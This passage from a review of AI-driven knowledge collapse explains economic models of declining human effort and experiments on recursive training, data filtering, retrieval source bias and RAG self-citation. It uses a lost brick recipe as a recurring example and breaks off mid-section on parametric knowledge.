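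AI might also add knowledge of its own. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let synthetic data contribute a fixed amount of new information each period, which enters the equation alongside λ*Ne*, so shared knowledge can no longer settle at zero. With *d* = 0.1 and one unit of synthetic information per period, the precision of shared knowledge would settle at 2.7 even if people made no effort, compared with a ceiling of 10. More accurate advice still discourages effort and lowers the long-run level. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind fields such as games and formal proofs, where a program can check whether a new result is correct, so unchecked text would not count.

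### Who keeps paying to find out

In 1988, Alan Rogers described a population in which some people put effort into finding out for themselves what works, and others save that effort by copying. Copiers do well at first, because most of the people they can copy have found out for themselves. As copying spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who find out for themselves. By then the average person is no better off than before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

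Le applies this to people who can ask an AI model trained on what people write. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and that finding it out costs *c*, which leaves 1 − *c*. Asking the model costs almost nothing and gives a correct answer with probability *a*. While *a* is greater than 1 − *c*, more people ask, fewer write down anything new, and later models become less accurate. If *a* falls below 1 − *c*, people go back to finding out. The process settles at

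*a* = 1 − *c*

If finding out costs 0.3, the model ends up right 70 per cent of the time, however advanced it is.

Someone has to keep supplying new findings to hold the model at that level. If copying is perfect and a fraction *u* of facts changes between one model and the next, the share of the training text that must be fresh is

*f* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*))

With *c* = 0.3 and 5 per cent of facts changing, *f* is about 12 per cent. It rises to 29 per cent if copying preserves only nine facts in ten. Even if facts never changed, that imperfect copying would require 19 per cent. More people have to find things out for themselves if models write part of the training text directly. With perfect copying and 5 per cent of facts changing, the share is about 18 per cent when models write 30 per cent of the text, and 31 per cent when they write 60 per cent.

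The result is worse for rare knowledge because it costs more to find. If *c* is 0.8, the model settles at 20 per cent accuracy, and just over 1 per cent of its training text is fresh. If finding a fact costs more than it is worth to any one person, nobody looks for it, and the model eventually loses it. A trip to the district archive could easily cost one builder more than a brick recipe is worth to them, even if the recipe's value to all builders together would be many times the cost of the trip.

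The strict paradox depends on everyone facing the same cost of finding things out. Le also simulated costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, with AI writing 30 per cent of the text. The AI was right 81 per cent of the time, and the average payoff rose from 0.70 without AI to 0.84 with it. People with low costs kept finding things out themselves, and those with high costs gained most from asking the AI. For example, a retired builder who lives next to the archive and likes reading old notebooks could find information that everyone else then gets from the AI.

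In Le's simulations, a model that gave whichever answer was most common in its training text needed 32 per cent fresh text, instead of 12, to reach the same accuracy, because a new fact had to outnumber the old version before the model would output it. Such a model would also repeat a popular error instead of a correct account found in only one notebook.

Making answers easy to check can help. Suppose checking an answer against the world lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, and people who find an error then work out the right answer themselves. Some people check and others simply ask, and both accuracy and the average payoff settle at about 0.93. Le concludes that AI systems should make it easy for users to verify an answer against a source, for example by linking to a scan of the notebook page if one exists. Le derived and simulated these results but has not tested them with trained models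 or real users.

### Where the models disagree

When costs are equal, the population in Le's model ends up no worse off than it was without AI, but the population in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can lose all its general knowledge. The outcomes differ because anyone in Le's model who pays *c* gets the right answer, even if everyone else has forgotten it, while nobody in the other model can rebuild general knowledge alone.

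The notebook fits Le's model as long as it exists and someone can understand it. But a recipe may read "slake until ready" and depend on the reader's training for the rest. If only a working community of lime builders knows what "ready" looks like, losing that community could make the notebook useless, which is much closer to the collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

Other models give intermediate results. Le reports that Collins and colleagues simulated people who could learn from an AI system that tracks the population's average. Rogers' paradox persisted unless people could override the AI after copying failed. In a model by Baumann and colleagues, which Le also describes, a generative model becomes less beneficial as more people use it, and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

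How strongly people cut back their effort when its return falls is an open question. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that the results of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues all depend on this elasticity, which was not measured. The model predicts collapse only when the elasticity is high. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the return to effort reduces effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi expect large differences between fields, because licences, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers studying even when AI answers well. Many people who look after rare knowledge, such as amateur local historians, do it because they enjoy it, and AI may barely affect how much they do, though it may have a larger effect on students working to a deadline.

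Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and counting what their members contribute publicly. Such counts are hard to interpret because falling activity on the programming site Stack Overflow, for example, could mean that people reason less or that they now reason in private chats. People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish the results, which could increase shared knowledge.

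Another test they propose, whether the quality of AI advice gradually declines, would not settle much. They treat this decline as the model's most distinctive prediction, but Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of the advice fixed, so shared knowledge can collapse in their model without the advice getting worse.

Kallel and El Louadi's objection about original research by AI is stronger. They consider it unrealistic to assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and point to the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in their extension on synthetic data, but keep AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow with AI's accuracy, and shared knowledge can then rise instead of falling. Their assumption seems better, since a system that gives better advice will often be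 better at research too.

Research can replace only knowledge that someone can work out or test. Reasoning cannot recover a baptism date from an unread parish register. The limestone brick is a mixed case. An AI system could use the chemistry of lime to suggest recipes, and a builder could fire a few bricks to see which ones hold. That might produce a good brick, but without the notebook nobody could tell whether it matched the last artisan's.

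## Experiments that train models on their own output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on recursive training in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, July 2024). They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations.

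They scored each model by its *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text that it had not trained on:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *P*(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity worsened from 20 to 28. When they mixed a random tenth of the original text into every round, performance fell only slightly.

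The deterioration was easier to see in the generated text than in the average scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Part of the narrowing came from how the text was generated. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step, then outputs the most probable one at the end. This suppresses unusual wording even if the model has learned it perfectly. But every continuation began from a block of human text, which probably slowed the decline.

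Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in language models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error rose under replacement, even when the synthetic set grew each generation, as their regression analysis had predicted. It stayed level or fell under accumulation. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the experiment is a poor test of whether rare knowledge is lost.

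### Counting rare words

Le used a much simpler model, a trigram model, to count its losses exactly. It predicts each word mainly from the two words before it, using counts from its training text. Le trained series of these models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks per generation. Rare words were those outside the book's thousand most frequent. The table shows the share of the original rare words still in the training text after twelve generations.

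| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept, Darwin | Rare words kept, Melville | Perplexity on Darwin, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.20 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| All past data kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

A little fresh text had a large effect. Each fresh batch made up a tenth of the training text and contained only 15 per cent of Darwin's rare words. The series still kept 49 per cent, because words from earlier batches survived for a while as copies.

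Keeping all past data guarantees the perfect score, since the original text never leaves the training set. Perplexity still rose by about a third, so the models got worse at predicting human text even though every rare word was still in their training data.

The fresh data were also unusually helpful because they were other sentences from the same book, where a word that Darwin used three times has a good chance of coming up again. New writing on the web might not include the brick recipe.

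Le repeated the test with OPT-125m and Wikipedia text, sampling at random and without human prompts. After ten generations of training only on its own output, the model kept 59 per cent of the rare words, and its perplexity rose from 47 to 102. It kept 69 per cent of the rare words with 10 per cent fresh text, 81 per cent with 30 per cent, and 89 per cent with 50 per cent.

Sampling loss alone would have left only 0.33 in the synthetic series, so something else was restoring rare words. Le suspected the original weights, because every generation started from the published OPT-125m, which had learned many rare words before the experiment began.

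Le trained successive generations of OPT-125m on abstracts of computer science papers written after the model's original training. Some series restarted from the published weights each time, and others continued from the previous generation's weights. Both received 30 per cent fresh text. In late generations, the restarted models gave rare words a probability about 38 per cent lower than models trained entirely on fresh text did. For common words, the shortfall was 19 per cent. In the series that continued from earlier weights, the shortfall for rare words was 56 per cent and still growing. Old models may therefore be worth keeping, as old collections of text are, because restarting from them reduces the loss of rare words.

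### Answers that used to be true

Besides losing words, which are easy to count, a model can retain a fact after it has stopped being true. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and generated sentences such as "X lives in Y" in sixteen wordings. The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each training set, and the 1,000 most obscure about once each. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a fixed probability. Le then asked OPT-125m where everyone lived.

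Even before any recursive training, a model trained on entirely fresh text got 99 per cent of the prominent people right but only 31 per cent of the obscure ones.

The results below are for series with 30 per cent fresh text, averaged over all 2,000 people and the sixth to tenth generations.

| | Nobody moves | 40% move each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted from the published weights | 19% correct | 12% correct, 8% name a former city |
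| Continued from the previous weights | 65% correct | 28% correct, 21% name a former city |
| Entirely fresh text | 55% correct | 53% correct, at most 3% name a former city |

Someone using the continued model in a fast-changing world would get a former address for about one person in five, and nothing in the answer would show that the address was out of date.

Continuing from earlier weights helped a great deal when facts stayed the same, although it had made the loss of rare words worse in the computer science abstracts. The two results would be consistent if continued training strengthens what fresh text keeps repeating, such as the fictional addresses that appeared in every round, and weakens what only the original training supplied. A recipe that nobody repeats would then fade even though it never goes out of date.

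### Why filters for likely text remove rare material

Developers usually generate more synthetic text than they need and keep the best of it. One common test of quality is how probable the text is according to a model. Le generated twice as much text as needed in each round and kept the half with the best scores.

When a separate model trained on human sentences from the same book scored the sentences for filtering, only 2% of Darwin's rare words remained after twelve generations, compared with 20% without a filter. The text also got worse, with perplexity rising 11.2-fold instead of 7.7-fold. Keeping sentences whose word sequences matched human text left 3% of the rare words. Keeping a random half of the sentences made no difference, so the damage came from which sentences were kept rather than from discarding half of them.

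Filtering text by the model's own probabilities did little harm in the trigram model but severe harm in OPT-125m. After ten generations, the filtered OPT-125m series had 5% of its rare words left, compared with 57% for a series that kept a random half of the text. The filtered series' samples contained 267 different three-word sequences per thousand words, compared with 940 for the random half.

A filter of this kind scores a sentence by the average of −ln *P*(word) over its words and rejects sentences with high scores. If each of ten words has a probability of 1 in 50, the sentence scores 3.9. If one of them is replaced with a word that has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the score rises to 4.7. The filter therefore penalizes the dialect name of a plant resin in the same way as a typing error.

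Repeated filtering makes this much worse. Suppose the filter keeps half of all sentences but only a quarter of those that contain a certain rare word. Because the developer generates twice the text needed, each copy of the word produces an average of two copies before filtering and half a copy after it, so the expected number of copies halves every generation. A word that starts with a hundred copies has an expected 0.1 copies after ten generations, so the chance that it has disappeared is at least 90 per cent. Under plain resampling, that chance was about one in thirty million.

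Reversing the filter is not a good remedy. When Le favoured sentences with rare words, coverage rose to 0.56, but perplexity grew 12.3-fold, more than with no filter. A filter that uses only probabilities can't distinguish rare words from mistakes, so this one kept both.

Filters also remove some human-written text before any model trains on its own output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas, and that filtering removes minority dialects and small languages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the blocked-word list used to build C4, a widely used web corpus, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

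These filters can discard most of a dataset. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), one standard set of rules left 13 per cent of a pool of web text. Much of the rest was presumably junk, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, since small "high-quality" collections lack diversity. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also found training "surprisingly resilient" to looser filtering, which suggests that developers could keep more unusual text without making their models much worse. Filtering human text once also does less harm than filtering in every round of a loop, because the losses don't compound.

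### Which structures disappear first

The largest models in these repeated-training experiments had seven billion parameters. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, with 50,000 model-written passages in each. They restarted from the published weights each time and tracked grammar instead of vocabulary.

In one experiment, researchers sorted 50 English sentence structures into four groups by frequency. After ten generations of unfiltered training, the rarest group kept 32 per cent of its original variety, measured by entropy, and the most common group kept 88 per cent. Structures that depend on context disappeared first, including rhetorical questions and clefts, which single out one part of a sentence for emphasis, as in "it was the lime that failed". These context-dependent structures lasted 4.2 generations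 on average, compared with 8.7 for basic patterns such as subject, verb and object.

The models also began to regularise irregular verbs. By the third generation, they wrote "wringed" for "wrung", but after ten generations they still mostly used "went", which is much more common. Irregular forms declined by 43 per cent in English, and German and Turkish also became more regular.

Some of this loss comes from the sampling settings, which cut off the least probable options at every step. Losing cleft sentences also doesn't lose facts, because plainer sentences can state them. The experiment is more worrying for knowledge of language itself, where the rare form is what needs to be preserved. For example, a verb form that only older speakers use has no plainer equivalent.

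Guo and colleagues also tried a different kind of filter, in which a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements agreed with each other, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Training on the highest-scoring 70 per cent reduced the decline in irregular forms from 43 to 15 per cent. It also preserved the systematic relation between the form and meaning of sentences, which training on a random 70 per cent did not. So filtering does not always speed up loss, and testing whether text communicates something can work better than testing whether it is probable. But this filter doesn't check passages against the world, so a clear, consistent recipe for the wrong brick would pass.

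### One model or several

Each of these experiments passed all its text through a single series of models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the same Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then divided it equally among the copies again.

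A single model did best at first because it had seen all the human text. In one family of models, it had the lowest perplexity averaged over the first one, two or three rounds, but four models did best over all ten. When the models had 350 million weights instead of 125 million, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Adding 10 per cent real text to each round narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

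Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, but may still learn from what another model has written. Part of the effect may also arise because each of the sixteen models trains on only a sixteenth of the text, and so receives less of the poor synthetic material. Hodel and West accept that smaller portions help once the text has become bad, but their further tests indicate that portion size doesn't explain the whole difference.

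When the text is divided among sixteen models, only one of them is trained on a fact that appears once, but the fact makes up sixteen times as large a share of that model's training text. The experiment measured average perplexity and didn't track individual facts, so it can't show which effect matters more. It also divided the text at random, whereas a model for one district or one trade would concentrate related records, which might help much more.

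### Losses that the usual scores miss

A model's range can narrow while its test scores improve. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its own output from Wikipedia text. Over the first two generations, perplexity on human text improved from 30.9 to 23.0, while the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples fell from 3.48 to 2.64. Perplexity then rose to 50 by the fourth generation and 208 by the tenth. In all five runs on children's stories, the narrowing came before the visible damage, typically by two generations.

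The delay matters because later generations are harder to repair. In one run on stories, a brief retraining with 0.5 per cent real text lowered the second-generation model's perplexity to 64, but the eighth-generation model's only to 124. Zhang still had the real text, so a longer retraining with 10 per cent real text could bring both to about 40.

Word counts can also make collapse look faster than it is. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that a popular program for running language models applies one seed to every prompt in a batch. If researchers reuse that seed in each generation, the same random draws favour the same phrases each time, and training reinforces them.

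In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations. When Liu and Han used a new random seed for each generation and changed nothing else, the share ended at 0.95. When they used a separate seed for every prompt, it stayed at 0.98 or above in all seven models that had rapidly become repetitive.

Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the data from one published study, where three quarters of the texts in one round appeared 54 to 60 times each. They did not check how many other studies it affects. The fault can't explain the original result of Shumailov and colleagues, who generated text with beam search, which makes no random draws.

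Even with fixed seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested got slowly worse, and three became incoherent. One of those three produced long runs of symbols in 93 per cent of its samples, but because the samples all differed, it still scored as highly diverse on a count of unique sequences.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, came closer to measuring knowledge. They trained two small models to answer questions about medical research, then retrained them three times on their own answers. Control models went through the same number of rounds with the original human answers. They scored each answer by how closely the diseases and chemicals it named matched those in an expert's answer, with 1 being a perfect match.

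The disease score of the larger model, with three billion weights, fell by 0.13, while the control's rose by 0.01. Of the diseases and chemicals the model named, the share that appeared in the research text supplied with the question fell by 24 percentage points. The control's answers shrank from 43 to 38 words, but the model's grew from 42 to 60, which might well make them seem more thorough to a reader.

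The scoring required identical wording, so a correct synonym counted as a miss. Bhandari and Lingthep also had the models choose the most probable word at every step, which favours common names. But the control shows that repeated training alone did not cause the losses.

### Larger models and mixed data

The models in these repeated loops had at most seven billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, and the only new text they received was what the researchers supplied. No user noticed that an answer had changed, and nobody went to an archive to replace a lost fact. The experiments show what happens if the loop runs undisturbed, but they don't measure how often it does so in practice.

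Experiments with more realistic mixtures of ordinary and model-written text are larger but usually run for a single round. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand models at Meta, with up to three billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. Models trained on one-third web pages that another model had rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same average error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Models trained only on textbook-style material that another model had written from keywords did notably worse.

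One likely reason is that a rephrased page starts from a human document, so its names and details can carry over, while an invented textbook can contain only what the model that generated it already had. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text in their single round, but they measured average error, which barely changes when rare facts are lost. They found higher error on some words that were common in the test texts but rare or absent in training, and no single training set covered all of these words.

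*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) reports a less favourable result for mixtures with textbook-style text. As the synthetic share grew, perplexity rose and the average score on ordinary tasks fell gradually, though only from 33.6 at 25 per cent synthetic text to 32.7 at 100 per cent. Meanwhile, error on the training text went down, because synthetic text is easier to predict, so a developer who tracked only training error would have seen an improvement.

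Repeated rephrasing can lose details even when it preserves the general meaning. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested this by having a language model rewrite clinical notes five times, each time from its previous version. Models trained on the rewritten notes predicted whether a patient would return to hospital about as well after five rewrites as after one. Their accuracy in assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on fine detail, declined gradually and sometimes by a large margin. The researchers never retrained the model that rewrote the notes, so these details were lost without recursive training.

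## Experiments in which AI systems retrieve AI-written documents

A model's answers can narrow even if nobody retrains it. When a system answers from retrieved documents, a ranking program picks a few from the collection, and the model draws on some of those more than others. If somebody publishes the answer, it joins the collection, and the next search may pick it in place of an original. Suppose a builder asks about lime bricks and the search returns five pages, one of which describes the Tamil method. If the answer omits that method and several people post versions of the answer, the next builder's five pages may not mention it.

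The notebook's transcript may slip only from fifth place to fifteenth, but a system that retrieves the top five results no longer uses it. This loss can happen much faster than loss through training, because a new page can change answers as soon as the search index includes it.

### What search rankers put first

Older keyword rankers, such as the widely used BM25, score a document by the words it shares with the question and give rare words more weight. Neural rankers convert the question *q* and the document *d* into lists of numbers, *h*(*q*) and *h*(*d*), and many score the match by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

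score = ⟨*h*(*q*), *h*(*d*)⟩

Developers usually train neural rankers on documents people have marked as relevant. A neural ranker can match "lime" to a page where it appears only as "burnt limestone", but its scores may also reflect anything else the marked documents had in common.

For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. In a sample of 100 pairs, human judges almost always found the two versions equally relevant. On the abstracts, however, a neural ranker called TAS-B put a relevant original first for 20 per cent of questions and a relevant rewrite first for 32 per cent. BM25 favoured the originals, by 27 per cent to 21. The gap was widest for one of the programs that reorder the first results, which put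 originals first for 20 per cent of questions and rewrites first for 40 per cent. Dai and colleagues call the neural rankers' preference for rewrites *source bias*.

Source bias can occur without any loss of facts, since a faithful rewrite contains the same facts as its original. An AI version of the notebook that kept the whole recipe might even make the recipe easier to find. The danger is a rewrite that drops details, as the clinical notes did after repeated rephrasing, but still ranks above the original.

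In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reran three of the four neural rankers that Dai and colleagues had tested and found the same bias towards AI text, but they did not find it in neural rankers generally. All three rerun rankers had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages marked as relevant. Before that training, on the collection of abstracts, one of them, Contriever, ranked human originals first for 28 per cent of questions and AI rewrites first for 23 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 24 and 31 per cent. Other rankers without such training leaned towards human text on one collection and AI text on the other.

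Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural rankers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of ranker and collection, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results. Training three of those eight on MS MARCO shifted their rankings towards AI text on most collections.

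It is less clear what the rankers learn from the labels. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposed that rankers overrate predictable, low-perplexity text. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant do too. But across 57.6 million question-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and a ranker's score was never stronger than −0.033. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the rankers' internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Predictable wording is probably a small part of the explanation.

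### Why a practical guide may be harder to find

A ranker that treated human and AI text equally could still be bad at finding rare knowledge. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) measured how easily rankers find a document by averaging 1/rank over all the questions it answers, with ranks below 100th place counted as zero. A document that answers two questions, ranking first for one and fourth for the other, scores (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

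They then trained a simple classifier to guess whether people had marked a document as relevant, using a ranker's numbers for that document and without seeing any question. On most collections, neural rankers found documents that the classifier scored high more easily than those it scored low, even though every document in the comparison was relevant to its question. BM25 showed no consistent pattern.

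High-scoring documents tended to be self-contained overviews of mainstream topics, and low-scoring ones niche, fragmentary or technical. Among answers from the question site Stack Exchange, theoretical explanations scored high and practical step-by-step guides scored low. The brick recipe would likely score low because it is a step-by-step guide to a niche subject, probably with much of its context missing.

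Long documents, or those that name many people and places, might be easier to match, so Valentini and colleagues paired otherwise similar Wikipedia paragraphs from the top and bottom tenths of the scores and had a language model write questions for each. The neural rankers still found the high-scoring paragraphs much more easily than the low-scoring ones, while the gap was considerably smaller for BM25.

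They also showed in a small artificial test that skewed labels can cause such a gap. They added a meaningless tag to 90 per cent of the relevant training documents and 10 per cent of the others, and rankers trained on these data had trouble finding relevant documents without the tag. The evidence for real rankers is only correlational, and all the collections were in English. Valentini and colleagues found no fall in average search quality.

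### Human text over ten rounds

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated what happens as AI answers accumulate in a search index. The researchers started with a collection of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four standard sets. In the first round, five language models each wrote a short document from memory for each question, and the researchers added all of these documents to the collection. In later rounds, the models also received the top five search results before writing.

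Search improved at first. On one set of trivia questions, BM25 initially found a correct answer in its top five results for 62.5 per cent of questions, and this rose to 82 per cent. But by the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10 per cent of the top 50 results on every question set.

The experiment's design accounts for much of that fall. Each round added five AI documents per question, so by the tenth round the collection held 50 for each question, enough to fill the top 50 results. Real AI pages rarely answer one person's exact question, and the experiment added no new human documents. The first round is better evidence of a ranking effect, because each question then had only five AI documents competing with the whole human collection. The AI documents took more than 80 per cent of the top five places with one neural ranker and between 20 and 58 per cent with BM25, though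 part of their advantage may be that they answered the question directly.

The models' answers did not become less accurate over the ten rounds, but the search results changed. Nearly all the top documents came to contain the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost none did for questions they answered wrongly. After the early rounds, the models' answers switched between right and wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of questions in any round. This makes a rare fact hard to find if the models get it wrong, because a correct human document may still exist but rank below documents that repeat the error.

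Chen and colleagues also switched to more capable models over successive rounds. On one question set, the share of correct answers rose from 29.5 to 33.7 per cent, but human-written text still fell from 78 to 6 per cent of the top five results, even with BM25. Better models may repeat fewer errors but still fail to keep the original sources among the top results.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

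Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, measured how much the answers themselves narrowed. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the term for answering from retrieved documents.) They used 1,019 questions and started each simulation with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In every round, a model answered the question ten times. It then expanded one or more answers into online articles, with instructions not to change their substance. These articles became available as sources for the next round.

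The experiment had three versions. In *Replace All*, articles written by the AI system replaced every source after the first round. In *Replace One*, one of these articles replaced one original source each round. In *Search*, the original sources stayed in a pool, one AI-written article joined them each round, and a search program chose the ten most relevant passages.

Most questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in a city. Druck and Smith counted the answers to these questions as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. The other questions asked for general advice, and their answers counted as collapsed when another model classified every sampled pair as paraphrases. The table shows the share of questions for which GPT-5.2 Chat's answers collapsed.

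| Version | Rounds | Named things, start → end | General advice, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. Collapse often began immediately. In Replace One, a single self-written article raised the share of collapsed questions about named things from 3 to 23 per cent. Replacing every source raised it only to 29 per cent. In a control without self-written articles, the answers varied no more than expected from repeated sampling.

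Items mentioned in only a few of the first answers were the most likely to disappear. Chance also affected what survived. The game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten first answers about the best video games and in none of the last ten. When Druck and Smith ran one question nine times, different names survived each time.

To find out why one article had so much influence, the researchers checked which sources the model cited in the second round. It cited 39 per cent of the articles it had written itself, 9 per cent of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7 per cent of the human-written ones. Being AI-written therefore made little difference in itself. The model's own articles answered the question more directly, but even among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited 38 per cent of its own articles and 13 per cent of the others.

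Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own writing, though they can't tell whether style or content is responsible. A simpler explanation may be that the article, which started as an answer based on all the original sources, summarises them and so can support nearly every sentence of the next answer. None of the eight qualities they scored directly measures this overlap. A summary by a person or a different model might have a similar effect, and adding one in each round would have made a useful second control.

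Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm, and many of their questions are the kind marketers care about. About three quarters of the simulations used questions that asked for "best of" lists or similar comparisons, and the researchers deliberately left out questions with one correct answer. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about rare facts, though a little-known entry on a list is in a similar position. The simulations also added no new human writing. If a Search pool started with ten original pages, the system itself would have written about three quarters of the pool after 30 rounds, a far harsher setting than an index of the whole web. Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that this collapse is already happening. Checking how often the loop occurs would require audits of the sites that deployed AI search systems cite.

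### Several models with one document store

Since separate runs ended with different names, several AI systems might preserve variety between them even if each one narrowed. That becomes less likely if they all draw on the same documents. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, tested this with small models from American, Chinese and French companies. The shared store began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, some hopeful, some neutral and some negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model received a random half of the store, wrote one sentence on the future of Bitcoin and added it to the store. After *t* rounds, the AI-written share was

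3*t* / (20 + 3*t*)

which reaches 90 per cent at *t* = 60. By then, a measure of the distance between the models' average answers had fallen from over 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers had also become nearly identical.

The answers converged without any ranking, so biased search isn't necessary for convergence. They also converged even though all 20 human posts stayed in the store. Keeping old data does much to protect rare items in the models of recursive training, but here AI-written documents outnumbered the originals. The experiment added no new human posts and used only one question, which asked for an opinion about Bitcoin. Such an opinion is easier to shift than a recorded fact. Wang and colleagues also proved convergence for a simplified mathematical version of the system.

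### What remedies achieve

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies in their ten-round simulation. The first increased variety by removing the most repetitive documents from the top five until the rest shared few enough three-word sequences. Answers stayed at least as accurate as before, but only a little human text was preserved. The second used an AI-text detector to exclude machine-written documents. On one question set, over 30 per cent of the top five was still human-written after ten rounds. However, accuracy fell by more than 14 per cent on the trivia questions, perhaps because the detector also rejected useful human documents. The human share continued to decline under both remedies.

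Developers can also correct the ranker. Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever an AI rewrite scored higher than its human original:

penalty = α × max(0, score of rewrite − score of original)

On the scientific abstracts, the preference shifted gradually from AI text to human text as α increased. Searches of the human-only collection worked as well as before or better. Developers can therefore choose how far to favour human writing, at least where they have paired versions to train on.

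Huang and colleagues found a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the rankers' numbers for AI and human versions of the same passages, which gave a direction *n* of length 1, and removed that component from each document's numbers *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − ⟨*v*, *n*⟩*n*

On five collections, this left 10 to 67 per cent of the original preference for AI text, depending on the ranker. They also changed the irrelevant examples used in training so that they resembled the relevant ones in style. That cut the average preference by about three quarters, but the ranker became worse at finding relevant documents.

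Provenance labels affect a later step, when the model decides which sources to credit. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that telling three models who or what had written each source changed the quality of their citations by 3 to 18 per cent, and that models can favour sources labelled as human-written. This preference could counteract source bias, but it would also reward anyone who falsely labelled machine-written text as human.

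These tests measured the balance between human and AI text or the accuracy of answers to standard questions, not whether a search could find obscure documents. A ranker without source bias might rank the notebook's transcript as high as an AI rewrite of it, but still put both far below pages about cement. Running a keyword search alongside the neural one might help more, because matching a dialect word for a plant resin would then raise the transcript's rank considerably, if the builder knew the word.

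Detectors and labels also miss some of the ways AI output gets into the documents that AI systems retrieve. Druck and Smith point out that a person may ask a model for a list and then write the article without further help. The article would be correctly labeled as human-written, but its content is still the model's answer.

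## Tests of how well AI models know rare facts

A model that answers without searching depends on its parametric knowledge, which it acquires mostly through repetition. Suppose a training sentence states that Dante was born in Florence, and the model gives "Florence" a probability *P* at that point. Training on the sentence raises the model's score for "Florence" in proportion to 1 − *P*. With *n* such sentences, the total push is roughly

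*n* × (1 − *P*)

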